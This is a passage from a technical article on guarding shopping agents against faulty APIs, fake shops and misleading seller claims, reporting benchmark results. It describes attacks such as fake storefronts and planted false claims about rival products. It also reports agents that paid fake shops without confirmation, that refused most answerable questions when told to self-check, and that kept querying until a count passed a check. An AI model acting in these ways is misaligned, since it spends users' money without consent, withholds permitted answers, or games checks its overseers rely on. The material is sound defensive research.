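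- **Returned records.** If the API returns a list, the harness checks that every record meets the conditions, that none appears twice and that the length of the list matches the reported total.

Checking parameter names takes little work and can lead to a correct answer. When Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name changed, 89.8% of answers were wrong. With the name check alone, 21.0% were wrong and 70.8% were correct, because the agent learned of the mistake and could rewrite its request. The check can't detect a bad value under a valid name. When the documentation had a wrong date format instead, every answer was wrong with the name check alone. Adding the swapped-value check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, mostly because the agents gave no answer.

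### Releasing, warning or withholding

If a result passes every check, the harness releases it to the model. If it fails, the harness sends the same call once more and releases the new result only if that passes. This fixes temporary faults, such as a server that briefly returns bad data. In one benchmark, sending every call twice and keeping the second response did even better on short faults but did nothing for lasting ones. This method also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A shopping harness should repeat only calls that read data.

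If the second attempt also fails, the harness's response depends on how likely the check is to raise a false alarm. SilentGuard estimates this probability as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of sound results that have passed the check. If the estimate is 1% or lower, the harness withholds the value. If it is higher, the harness releases the value with a warning. SilentGuard treats exact checks as having no false alarms, so the harness always withholds a value that still fails one.

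Other checks, such as limits on prices, are learned from past examples. Suppose a shop's delivery charge has been €5.90 on all 30 orders a harness has observed. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1/32, or about 3%, so a different charge would only produce a warning. After 98 such orders, the estimate would fall to 1%, and the harness would withhold a different charge. The formula assumes that future orders resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the shop has just changed its terms.

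When SilentGuard withholds a count, it removes the number from the response and tells the model that the result failed. The model may try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If it reports a number that never passed a check, the harness rejects the answer. The harness also rejects a count from a query with fewer conditions, so the model can't substitute the number of all 27-inch monitors for the number of new ones. After two rejections, the harness records the count as undetermined.

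### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested which parts of this design matter. Seven open models counted how many records in a 400-item catalogue met a set of two or three conditions, while the catalogue's API returned wrong counts without reporting an error. The models also did the same tasks with a working API.

| What the harness does | Wrong answers with a faulty API | Range across models | Correct answers with a working API |
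|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Checks the count and warns the model | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and the prompt lets the model say it cannot determine the count | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did little to prevent wrong answers, although the models' responses clearly reflected it. In a run with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound data to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain made a large difference, but only when combined with the evidence from the check. A prompt that gave permission without a check left 73.3% of answers wrong. Some models still gave the wrong value despite both the warning and permission to abstain, which is why the results ranged so widely.

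SilentGuard also repeats failed calls and adds a checklist to the prompt, so the last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of withholding. A separate experiment comes closer to isolating it. A second language model judged each count, with or without the results of the extra queries, and its verdict either went to the agent as advice or caused the harness to block the count. Without the query results, about 71% of answers were wrong whether the harness blocked or not. With them, 71.2% were wrong when the verdict was only advice, and 6.1% when the harness blocked. Blocking reduced errors only when the judge had the query results, and those results had little effect on most models unless the harness enforced the verdict.

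How the harness blocks a value also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only checked counts but left the number that failed the check visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. The agents kept trying other queries until one passed, then reported that count even if it answered a different question.

Newer and more capable models had the same problem. Without a guard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs, and the related models Terra and Luna did so in 62.3% and 59.0%. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3% but left Terra's and Luna's above 50%. When the researchers told the three models to run the identity check themselves, the models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy with a working API fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions. With SilentGuard, they gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of faulty runs and were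 correct in 98.1% of runs with a working API. The researchers ran these tests on the internal platform of their employer, the biotechnology company Genentech, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs.

Kaynar and colleagues also had more success with code than with a model's opinion. In an early version of their monitoring system, a second model judged whether answers were fabricated, and it rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. The final version uses code to look for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and to recalculate totals. It uses a model to check the remaining cases and to supervise the agent's steps after an error. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong or unsupported ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. If the agent receives only half the rows, a total calculated from them still matches the tool output. The system helped much less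 with such partial data, where wrong or unsupported answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

### The cost of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by reporting that the count could not be determined. In the faulty runs, 95.8% of its answers said this, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The API returned the same wrong count on every call, so a better answer was usually not possible.

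Dip and colleagues score agents by correct answers minus λ times wrong answers, where λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. In the faulty runs, SilentGuard scores 2.4 − 1.7λ and an unguarded agent scores 16.4 − 74.0λ. SilentGuard is better when λ exceeds about 0.2, which is likely for an agent that spends money. If a quarter of calls were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong.

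A harness can also try to repair a wrong count by recalculating it through other queries. When tested, this recovered 57.3% of the true counts on the faults it was designed for, but on six new kinds of fault it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified. These errors could do more harm than the original ones because users have more reason to trust a number marked as verified.

SilentGuard also did worse on the new faults, reducing wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The remaining errors came from faults that kept the identity true. For example, if an API counts every item whose name merely begins with the search term, all its counts can be too high and still add up.

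The identity can also fail when the count is right. Suppose three of the 60 monitors have no condition listed. The API may correctly return 45 new monitors and 12 that are not new, which add up to only 57. A sale between queries can also make the totals disagree. SilentGuard raised no such false alarms in 25 tests on live APIs, but a busy shop's stock changes more often than a research database does. The extra queries also take time. Faulty runs averaged 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 without it, although it made no extra model calls to check the results. A shop may also limit how many queries an agent can send.

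### Exact checks in a shopping task

A shopping agent collects several values that have to agree with each other, so simple arithmetic can test them together. It can rarely test a price alone, because no equation determines what a shop must charge for a monitor.

| Values that must agree | Example | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price × quantity + shipping + tax − discounts = order total | 2 × €219 + €12 shipping = €450; with 19% tax, €535.50 | Misread price, or missing shipping or tax |
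| Number of instalments × instalment = full price, if there is no interest or deposit | 12 × €21.58 = €258.96, close to €259 | An instalment recorded as the price |
| Price per kilogram × weight = pack price | €24 × 0.5 kg = €12 | Wrong pack size |
| Nights × nightly rate + fees = hotel total | 3 × €90 + €30 = €300 | Wrong dates or a missing fee |
| Offers received = total reported by the API | 20 received, 50 reported | A shortened list |
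| Each price ≥ the one before it, in a list sorted from low to high | €189, €219, €205 | An ignored sort request |

The order total is the most useful of these because it covers everything the user will pay. For Record A, the harness has a price of €24.90. Adding €5.90 for delivery gives an expected total of €30.80, but the shop's cart shows €254.90, so the harness should stop the order.

The harness has to use the price the agent based its choice on. If it took all the numbers from the cart, it would calculate €249.00 + €5.90 = €254.90 and find no error. That would show that the shop's total is correct, but not that the agent compared the right prices.

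The size of a mismatch can help explain it. If the harness had recorded the trade supplier's €219 price as including tax, its expected total for two monitors with delivery would be €450. The actual total of €535.50 is exactly 19% higher, which suggests that the supplier added value-added tax. Once the harness confirms the tax treatment, it can correct its record of how this supplier quotes prices.

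Small mismatches may be due to rounding. The 19% tax on three items priced at €9.99 before tax is €5.70 if the shop rounds the tax on each item, and €5.69 if it rounds only the total. A tolerance of one cent per item would avoid most such false alarms. The harness also needs the currency and a list of the charges included in the total. The recalculation step that Kaynar and colleagues built sometimes misidentified the kind of total a task required, such as one converted to another unit, and rejected correct answers.

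A cart total is usually available only after the agent has chosen an offer. Checking it can prevent a bad purchase, but the agent then has to return to the comparison, since the wrong price may have led it to pass over a better offer. The harness can often test the other identities in the table as soon as it has read the page or response.

Most of the remaining evidence about a price is inexact, such as what the monitor cost last month. Under SilentGuard's rule, a price that failed a check against such evidence would usually reach the model with a warning, and most of the models in the counting tests disregarded warnings. A developer may therefore want the harness to hold back an unusual price before a purchase and either look it up elsewhere or pass it to a person for review, even if the check is only a learned one. This will delay some genuine bargains. If the agent is writing a report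 rather than buying something, the harness could print the warning next to the price, so that the reader sees it whatever the model does.

None of these equations would catch Record B if the dishonest seller charged the advertised price and never shipped the monitor. The €219 price and €5.90 delivery fee add up to the €224.90 total, so the record would pass. Dip and colleagues tested a similar case with an API rigged to return false counts that satisfied the identity, and their full check caught only 2.8% of them.

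## Deciding which sources may supply a value

The seller in Record B can post a price that has the right format and adds up at checkout. To block such a price, the harness has to check who supplied it. In admission control, ordinary code looks up a value's source (the party responsible for it) before the value enters the comparison. The code then admits the value, admits it only with corroboration, or refuses it.

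### Agents that bought from fake shops

Agents rarely check on their own whether a shop is genuine. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a 2025 test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop. The researchers opened the shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and paid without asking for confirmation. The test involved no injected command. The logo and web address were visibly wrong, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*.

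In other runs, Comet refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, and it benefits from alarming results. The researchers took Comet to the shop themselves, so the test also doesn't show whether Comet would have chosen that shop.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with no security vendor involved. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then gave agents ordinary tasks such as buying a product or booking a rental. The agents made the payment or took the equivalent final step on 11–35% of the scam sites, depending on which of six models they used. On sites that take money and never deliver, as Record B's seller would, the range was 16–49%.

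The agents rarely checked who ran a site. After the main sign of fraud had appeared, they opened an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of 492 deceived runs. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs. Hiding the web address barely changed the results, so the agents probably made little use of it.

The same models did much better when told to look around a site and judge whether it was a scam. They identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them, but they also called up to 9% of the legitimate sites scams, depending on the model. A harness could therefore have the model make this check as a separate step before buying from an unfamiliar shop. The detection rate would probably be lower for real shops, because Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a sign of fraud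 before payment, and they had to add the sign on about half the sites. A shop that lists a monitor at €219 and never sends it may show no such sign.

A one-sentence warning in the user's request that some sites may be scams also reduced deception, by 24 percentage points across three models. It lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points.

### Identifying the source

A harness can easily look up the wrong party. Wu and colleagues document a fake ALDI shop that appeared as the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels. The ad's landing page redirected visitors to a different domain after about a second. The University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* reports another top sponsored link, to a fake "official" shop for the hair-care brand Davines. The harness should therefore ignore a shop's position in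 the search results and check the address where the page finally loaded. It should check the address again at checkout, in case the shop sends the agent elsewhere to pay.

The harness then reduces the address to its registrable domain, the part that someone registers. For www.aldi.com.au, this is aldi.com.au. An address such as aldi.com.au.example.shop belongs to whoever registered example.shop, even though it begins with aldi.com.au. Code should compare the domains character by character. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models link a brand's name to its web and social media addresses when these look similar, and warns that impostors could exploit this with look-alike names.

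Once the harness has the source, it can apply rules like those in this example:

| Offer for the monitor | What the harness finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €252 | The domain is on the user's list of approved shops | Admit |
| €239 | The shop is not on the list, but its domain is six years old and a payment provider has verified the company | Admit with corroboration |
| €219 | The seller opened its marketplace account three weeks ago and has no completed sales | Admit with corroboration |
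| €124 | The domain is nine days old, and the page carries a national retailer's name | Refuse |

Different values need different corroboration. The manufacturer's site can confirm the screen size or whether the monitor has a height-adjustable stand. Only the seller can confirm what it charges, so for a price the harness needs evidence that the seller will honour it. A marketplace that holds the payment until delivery reduces the risk but doesn't prove that the seller will honour the price. If the harness finds neither such evidence nor payment protection for the €219 offer, it keeps the offer out of the ranking or asks the user.

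Code should also determine which sources fall into the middle category. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an artificial internet for testing agents. It omits sources of medium credibility because models in pilot experiments struggled to distinguish them from good and bad ones.

### Lists and domain age

An allow-list names the only sources that may supply values. It would have kept Comet out of the fake Walmart shop even though nobody had reported the shop yet. But the user misses good offers from shops that aren't on the list.

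Suppose the cheapest approved shop charges €252 for the monitor and an unlisted shop charges €239. The unlisted shop fails to deliver with probability p, in which case the user loses the money and buys from the approved shop. The expected cost of trying the unlisted shop is then 239 + 252p, which is less than €252 if p is below 13/252, or about 5%. If users recovered half the money from failed orders on average, the limit would be about 10%. An allow-list therefore makes most sense where fraud is common or refunds are difficult.

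A blocklist, by contrast, admits every source it doesn't name. Google Safe Browsing, which warns browsers about dangerous sites, was active in Comet but didn't block Guardio's shop, which is unsurprising because the shop was new. Research that Wu and colleagues cite found that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days, while an agent can pay a fake shop within minutes of its opening.

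Domain age helps with screening shops that are too new to appear on a blocklist. The harness can look up a domain's registration date through RDAP, a public lookup protocol, and require corroboration for any shop younger than, say, six months. It also needs a rule for missing dates. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset for warning readers about online misinformation, reports that 13% of its 2,672 domains returned no registration data. A cautious rule would treat these domains as new, but treating them as fraudulent would shut out honest shops because of a server error.

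Neither age nor a clean blocklist result establishes that a source is accurate. The median age of the domains in *CRED-1* with a known age was 14 years, and Safe Browsing flagged only two of the 2,672. Safe Browsing looks for malware and phishing pages, so an old site that publishes false statements can pass both checks. Popularity rankings miss both honest and dishonest small sites. Only 26% of the domains in *CRED-1* appeared in a list of the million most popular.

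### Verified merchants and marketplace sellers

A browser's padlock shows that the connection is encrypted, but a fake shop can have one too. A company or tax number on the page is also weak evidence, because a fraudster can copy a real company's number. Verification is more useful when a marketplace or payment provider has checked the company's documents and bank account and linked them to the account that receives the money. The buyer then has an identifiable company to pursue for a refund.

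A model may wrongly assume that a seller's statements are true because the seller's identity has been verified. When Louck and colleagues attached a valid digital signature to package descriptions containing a false claim, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The harness should use verification for its own decision and not pass a "verified" badge to the model as general evidence of reliability.

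On a marketplace, the domain identifies the platform, but a separate seller is usually responsible for the price. An allow-list that contains only the marketplace's domain therefore admits every seller there. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for checking online content that addresses the same problem on social media. For a link to the BBC's news account on X, the tool assesses the account rather than all of x.com. A shopping harness can likewise assess the individual seller by looking up the seller's account number. It should take that number from the platform's structured data, because sellers can choose similar display names. If the platform is the seller, its own reputation applies.

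Schlichtkrull describes a case that even this lookup might miss. When resellers were asking up to $9,000 for a scarce graphics card in 2025, people posted fake eBay listings to catch automated buyers, with descriptions that warned humans away. A seller with an old account and good ratings could post such a listing, so an agent would have to read the description to avoid it.

Some developers want sellers' and agents' reputations to carry over between platforms. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes two proposed standards, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, that would record reputation on the Ethereum blockchain. Both were drafts with limited use in early 2026.

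### Why reputation shouldn't be left to the model

Models already favour some well-known sources over others, and this can cost the user money. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it disfavoured, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, the figure was 2%, and with two neutral sources it was 19%. These figures are medians across models and domains, and they count only cases where the model selected exactly one of the pair.

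The preferences are hard to justify as caution about fraud. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, and six avoided the hotel site Expedia. Khan and colleagues found that models also use credentials inconsistently. Models often weight a source differently depending on whether they are told its age or the year it was founded, even though the two are equivalent.

Instructions may not remove a model's preferences for certain sources. Khan and colleagues had little success telling models to disregard their preferences, although Song and colleagues reduced them with a prompt aimed at preconceptions about sources. Hiding the sources' names also weakened the preferences, so a harness that does its own admission control can choose which sellers to admit, then have the model compare their offers without seeing who made them.

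### Telling the model about a bad source

The harness can refuse a doubtful source or pass on its content with a warning. Schlichtkrull tested how much a warning helps, using 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Each scenario gave a model a task and a document containing false or misleading content, such as an advertisement for an investment with implausibly steady returns. The model had to say yes or no to passing the information on to the user.

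| What the model received with the document | Attacks passed on, range across 19 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7–98.3% |
| A fact-check refuting it | 3.3–76.7% |
| A warning about the source | 0–50.0% |
| Both | 0–31.7% |

The source warning helped all 19 models more than the fact-check did. Without either, the models did especially badly on useless products, relaying 98% of the attacks on average. Claude Sonnet 4 relayed none of the healthcare attacks but 90% of those for useless products.

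Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings for each scenario, an accurate fact-check and a critical description of the source, and added them to the prompt. A working system would have to produce them itself, and according to the paper, the best automated fact-checkers judge only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. Schlichtkrull also reports no results for honest documents with mistaken warnings, so the experiment doesn't measure how many good sources a model would reject because of them.

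General advice helped much less than a specific warning. Grok 3 passed on false content in 70.0% of attacks with most of its official system prompt, and in 65.0% when the prompt also included its usual advice to distrust sources and do its own research. With a warning about the particular source, those figures fell to 8.3% and 5.0%. Looking up sources is therefore likely to help more than further work on the prompt. But some models passed on false content even with both the advice and the warning, so the harness should withhold a shop's offer when there are good grounds to distrust the shop.

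### Claims about other sellers

A source that is reliable on one subject may lack authority on another. Louck and colleagues propose a standing check that applies admission control to individual claims. For example, a publisher may state facts about its own product but not about a rival's.

The check was developed for agents that choose software packages from a public catalogue. In one test case, the package connreef had a more recent release than its competitor, poolwarden, and 69 times as many downloads. But the agent installed poolwarden, whose description falsely claimed that connreef's developers had frozen it and that poolwarden was its successor.

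The check represents each claim by its speaker s, its subject u, the kind of fact p and the value v. A claim is admissible if

s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)

where AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform has designated to state facts of kind p. The value v doesn't appear in the rule, because the check never considers whether the claim is true. It works as follows:

1. The harness takes the publisher's identity from the catalogue's own data and attaches it to the description.
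2. A language model, separate from the agent, looks in the description for claims about other products on offer.
3. Code applies the rule to each claim.
4. If a claim fails, the harness removes the sentence containing it before the agent chooses. It leaves all other descriptions alone.

Here s is poolwarden's publisher and u is connreef. The catalogue hasn't designated poolwarden to report on the state of other packages, so the harness removes the sentence.

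With no defence, the attack succeeded in 72 of 72 cases against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 59 of 72 against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The check stopped 130 of these 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. It flagged six of 645 pairs (0.9%) of honest software descriptions and Amazon listings. It adds one model call and about 13% to the cost of a decision.

These results are less certain for other models. The attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions by 13 further models, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. Removing the offending sentence stopped all but 10.3% of those attacks, and some of the remainder were ordinary mistakes that the models also made with the whole description deleted. Individual verdicts also vary. When two models ran the check on the same 600 honest pairs, one flagged six and the other four, with only two in common.

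Telling an agent who made a claim may not stop it from relying on that claim. When Louck and colleagues presented each description to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a statement by its publisher, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases. The agent repeated that the claim came from the rival's publisher, then relied on it anyway. Adding a note that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. A label around the suspect sentence, which said that it must not determine the choice, reduced the number to three. In those three cases, the agent credited the claim to the catalogue because the catalogue had written the label. Schlichtkrull's source warnings probably worked better than a speaker's name because they gave the model a reason to distrust the source.

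In the monitor search, a shop with a higher price could claim that the cheaper monitor is discontinued and that its own model is the replacement. Louck and colleagues reran 90 shopping scenarios of this kind from an earlier paper. The false claim changed the choice in 39 of the 75 cases where the agent hadn't already preferred the promoted product, and the check flagged 89 of the 90 claims. When the agent was choosing by a displayed star rating, false claims changed at most 6.8% of choices. If code ranks the monitors by price, a claim that the cheaper one is discontinued can't change their order, but it could still lead a model to leave that monitor off the list.

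Record B's false price passes the standing check because the seller is both the speaker and the subject of the €219 claim (s = u). For the same reason, a seller's exaggerated claims about the quality of its own product also pass.

The check can also remove true and important claims. For example, one shop might correctly report that the manufacturer has recalled a monitor sold by another shop because of a faulty power supply. A platform can keep such warnings available by designating a product-safety authority as the source for recalls and the manufacturer as the source for discontinued models. The check would still remove the shop's statement, but the agent could get the same fact from a designated source.

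### Who gets shut out, and who gets in

Admission control hurts new honest shops most. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) note in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* that newly created domains are hard to assess because they have no reputation yet. If agents buy only from established sources, a new shop can't make the sales that would establish it. Such a shop could instead gain admission through corroboration. The harness could allow small orders from it, or orders through a marketplace that holds the payment, and raise the limit as deliveries arrive.

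Criminals can also take over a good reputation. When someone buys a domain from its owner, the original registration date usually stays the same, so a shop that opened yesterday can have a ten-year-old domain. An attacker who breaks into an honest shop's site gets its domain, its place on allow-lists and its verified identity. To limit this risk, a decision to admit a source should expire after a set time, or sooner if the domain's registration record or the account that receives payments changes. Neither measure helps if an intruder changes only the prices.

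A patient seller can build up a good reputation and then exploit it. Schlichtkrull mentions this pattern in financial fraud, where the fraudster earns trust before disappearing with the money. A marketplace seller might deliver cheap cables honestly for a year, then advertise the monitor at €219 and take 150 orders in a weekend, which would bring in €32,850 before the first buyers complained. The harness can make this less profitable by weighing the amount at stake as well as the seller's record. A year of delivering €5 cables is reasonable evidence that the seller will deliver another one, but weak evidence that they will deliver a €219 monitor. The same objection applies to reputation learned from a source's past accuracy.

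Whoever keeps the list gains power over the sources on it. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) describes how NewsGuard rates more than 10,000 web domains from 0 to 100 on nine criteria and treats a score below 60 as untrustworthy. The method is public, but someone still chose the criteria, their weights and the cut-off. A harness that applied such a cut-off would accept a site scoring 60 and reject one scoring 59, and it would need another rule for the many sites with no score. Where the sources are shops, a marketplace that keeps the list and also sells its own goods would have a commercial interest in verifying its competitors slowly.

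Louck and colleagues argue that an explicit list is still better than an agent's unstated trust in whatever publishers write, because outsiders can inspect and audit the list. They leave open who should settle disputes over an entry. This matters more if many agents share one list, since a shop could lose all of their business through one mistaken entry. At a minimum, the harness should record which rule excluded an offer and let the user see that record. In the monitor search, the user could then learn that a €239 offer existed and decide whether to trust the shop.

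## Weighing sources that disagree by their record of accuracy

Sources that pass admission control can still contradict each other. Suppose the user wants the version of the monitor with a height-adjustable stand. A product database lists its model number as 275H, while three shops list it as 275S. Only one number can be right, so the harness can compare how accurate each source has been. Researchers call this truth discovery, or data fusion. It works for facts with one true answer, such as a model number or a flight's departure time, but not for prices, because two shops can honestly charge different amounts.

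### From a record to a vote

The harness first needs an estimate of each source's accuracy, A, which is the share of its values that are true. If it has checked some of the source's past values, it can use a simple score:

A = (correct + 1) / (checked + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a short record from producing an extreme score. A source with no record gets 1/2, and a source that was right in its only check gets 2/3 instead of 1. Suppose the product database was right in 94 of 98 checks and each of the three shops was right in two of three. The database scores 95/100, or 0.95, and each shop scores 3/5, or 0.6.

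Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, show how to turn these accuracies into votes. They assume that each item has one true value and n possible false ones, and that a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the false ones. A source then gives the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first by the second shows how strongly the source's support favours a value. If the sources are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up like votes:

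weight = ln(nA / (1 − A))

With n = 10, the database has a weight of ln 190 = 5.25. Each of the three shops has a weight of ln 15 = 2.71, so their combined weight of 8.12 exceeds the database's. Their agreement counts because three independent shops would rarely pick the same one of ten wrong numbers by accident. But if two of the shops copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence. The three should then count once, and the database's weight of 5.25 exceeds their 2.71.

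The number of plausible mistakes also matters. If 275S, the version with a fixed stand, is the only number that anyone confuses with 275H, then n is 1. Three shops could easily make the same mistake, so the database wins even if the shops are independent. The shops win in this example only if there are at least three plausible false values.

| Assumption | Weight for 275H | Weight for 275S | Probability that 275H is right |
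|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shops, 10 possible false values | 5.25 | 8.12 | 5% |
| Two shops copied the third, 10 possible false values | 5.25 | 2.71 | 89% |
| Independent shops, 1 possible false value | 2.94 | 1.22 | 85% |

The probabilities assume that every possible model number was equally likely before the harness consulted any source. A harness that required 95% certainty would not accept either number in any of these cases and would look for another source, such as the manufacturer's page.

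### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Often the harness has no verified answers from which to calculate a record. Truth discovery then estimates the true values and the sources' accuracies together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general procedure:

1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. For each item, choose the value with the most weight behind it.
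3. Recalculate each source's accuracy from how often it gave the chosen values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

An example from Dong and colleagues shows how weighing sources by their accuracy can succeed or fail. Five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Source 1 is always right. Sources 4 and 5 copy from Source 3, and Source 5 adds a mistake of its own.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
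|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

With only the first three sources, a majority gives the right employer for everyone except Carey, for whom all three sources differ. On the other four researchers, Source 1 matches the majority every time, Source 2 three times and Source 3 twice. The simple formula gives the sources scores of 5/6, 4/6 and 3/6, so Source 1 breaks the tie with the correct answer, UCI.

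Adding the two copies reverses the result. The majority is now wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 3 and 4 match the majority every time and score 6/7, while Source 1 scores only 3/7. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the copied mistakes now come from the sources with the highest scores.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Two accurate sources will often agree, so agreement alone is weak evidence of copying. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence, because independent sources can be wrong in many different ways. The table applies the method of Dong and colleagues to two shops with accuracy 0.6 and ten possible false values. It assumes a copier takes 80% of its values from the other shop, as in their own test.

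| The two shops give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.552 | × 1.5 |
| The same false value | 0.4 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.016 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.323 | × 20 |
| Different values | 0.624 | 0.2 × 0.624 = 0.125 | ÷ 5 |

If the shops share two wrong model numbers and disagree about a third, the odds of copying rise about 80-fold. The harness then reduces the copier's vote but doesn't remove it, because a copier may have found some of its values independently. If all three shops in the monitor example are certain to depend on each other, the first keeps its full vote, the second keeps 20% and the third keeps 4%. Their votes total 3.36, less than the database's 5.25.

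Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists for computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common list was right for 71% of the 100. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The shops that others copied most weren't especially reliable, since a vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58%. The combined method took about three minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a simple vote, so a harness should update its records ahead of time rather than during a purchase.

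Copy detection has a circular weakness because it depends on identifying false values, and if the copiers form a majority, it may take their mistakes for the truth. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, demonstrates this with language models in place of websites. The test used 13 question-answering agents built on five base models. The largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, was also the least accurate. A majority vote was right on 62.4% of 160 exam questions. One method that needed no labelled answers gave each group of agents sharing a base model about one vote in total, and it was right on 71.6%. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

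Berti-Equille's discount doesn't depend on guessing which answers are wrong, but it reduces accuracy when the largest group is also the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no way to recognise this case without some known answers. For websites, the harness can look for direct signs of a shared origin, such as a credited data supplier or a search form embedded from another site.

### Stock and flight websites in 2011

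In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015, first published in 2012), Li, Dong and colleagues measured how often websites disagree. They collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites every weekday in July 2011, and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites every day that December. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be fairly clean, but the websites gave conflicting values for 70% of items. Only 70% of the correct values came from a majority of sources, and for more than 10%, at least as many sources gave the same wrong value.

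The researchers examined 25 items of each kind to find out why the values conflicted:

| Cause of conflict | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites defined the field differently | 46% | 33% |
| Websites linked the same symbol to different stocks | 6% | none |
| Out-of-date data | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong unit (76 billion instead of 76 million) | one case | none |
| No apparent cause except a mistake | 11% | 56% |

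A vote can't properly resolve the first kind of conflict, because both values may be right. For example, some websites gave the time a plane left the gate as its departure time, while others gave the time it took off. The harness should store these as separate fields. The percentages are rough, since the researchers examined few items and deliberately included the five with the most conflicting values in each group.

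Li and colleagues report that fusion methods found the right value for 96% of items on average, which matches the average of the best results for stocks (94.1%) and flights (98.7%). Other methods scored lower, and one found the right value for only 63.9% of flight items.

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 92.2% | 89.3% |
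| The same, with partial support for similar values | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| The same, with a separate accuracy for each field | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Overall accuracy, similar values and formats, and copy detection | 88.4% | 98.7% |

Copy detection helped most with flights because several inaccurate websites shared data, including a group of four with an accuracy of only 53%. With stocks, it did worse than choosing the most common value because it treated numbers very close to the truth as false, so accurate websites that agreed on them looked like copiers. A developer should therefore decide how much rounding to allow before looking for shared mistakes.

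Using more websites didn't always help. On the day that Li and colleagues studied most closely, most methods performed best with only the top five stock websites or the top nine flight websites, and did worse when the rest were added. For stocks, the best single website did as well as the best combination. An agent may therefore need only a few sources with well-checked records.

The researchers treated the airlines' websites as correct for flights, and a vote among five popular financial websites as correct for stocks, so errors on those websites could affect these measurements. The data are also 15 years old, and today's websites may disagree more or less often.

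### Letting a language model weigh the sources

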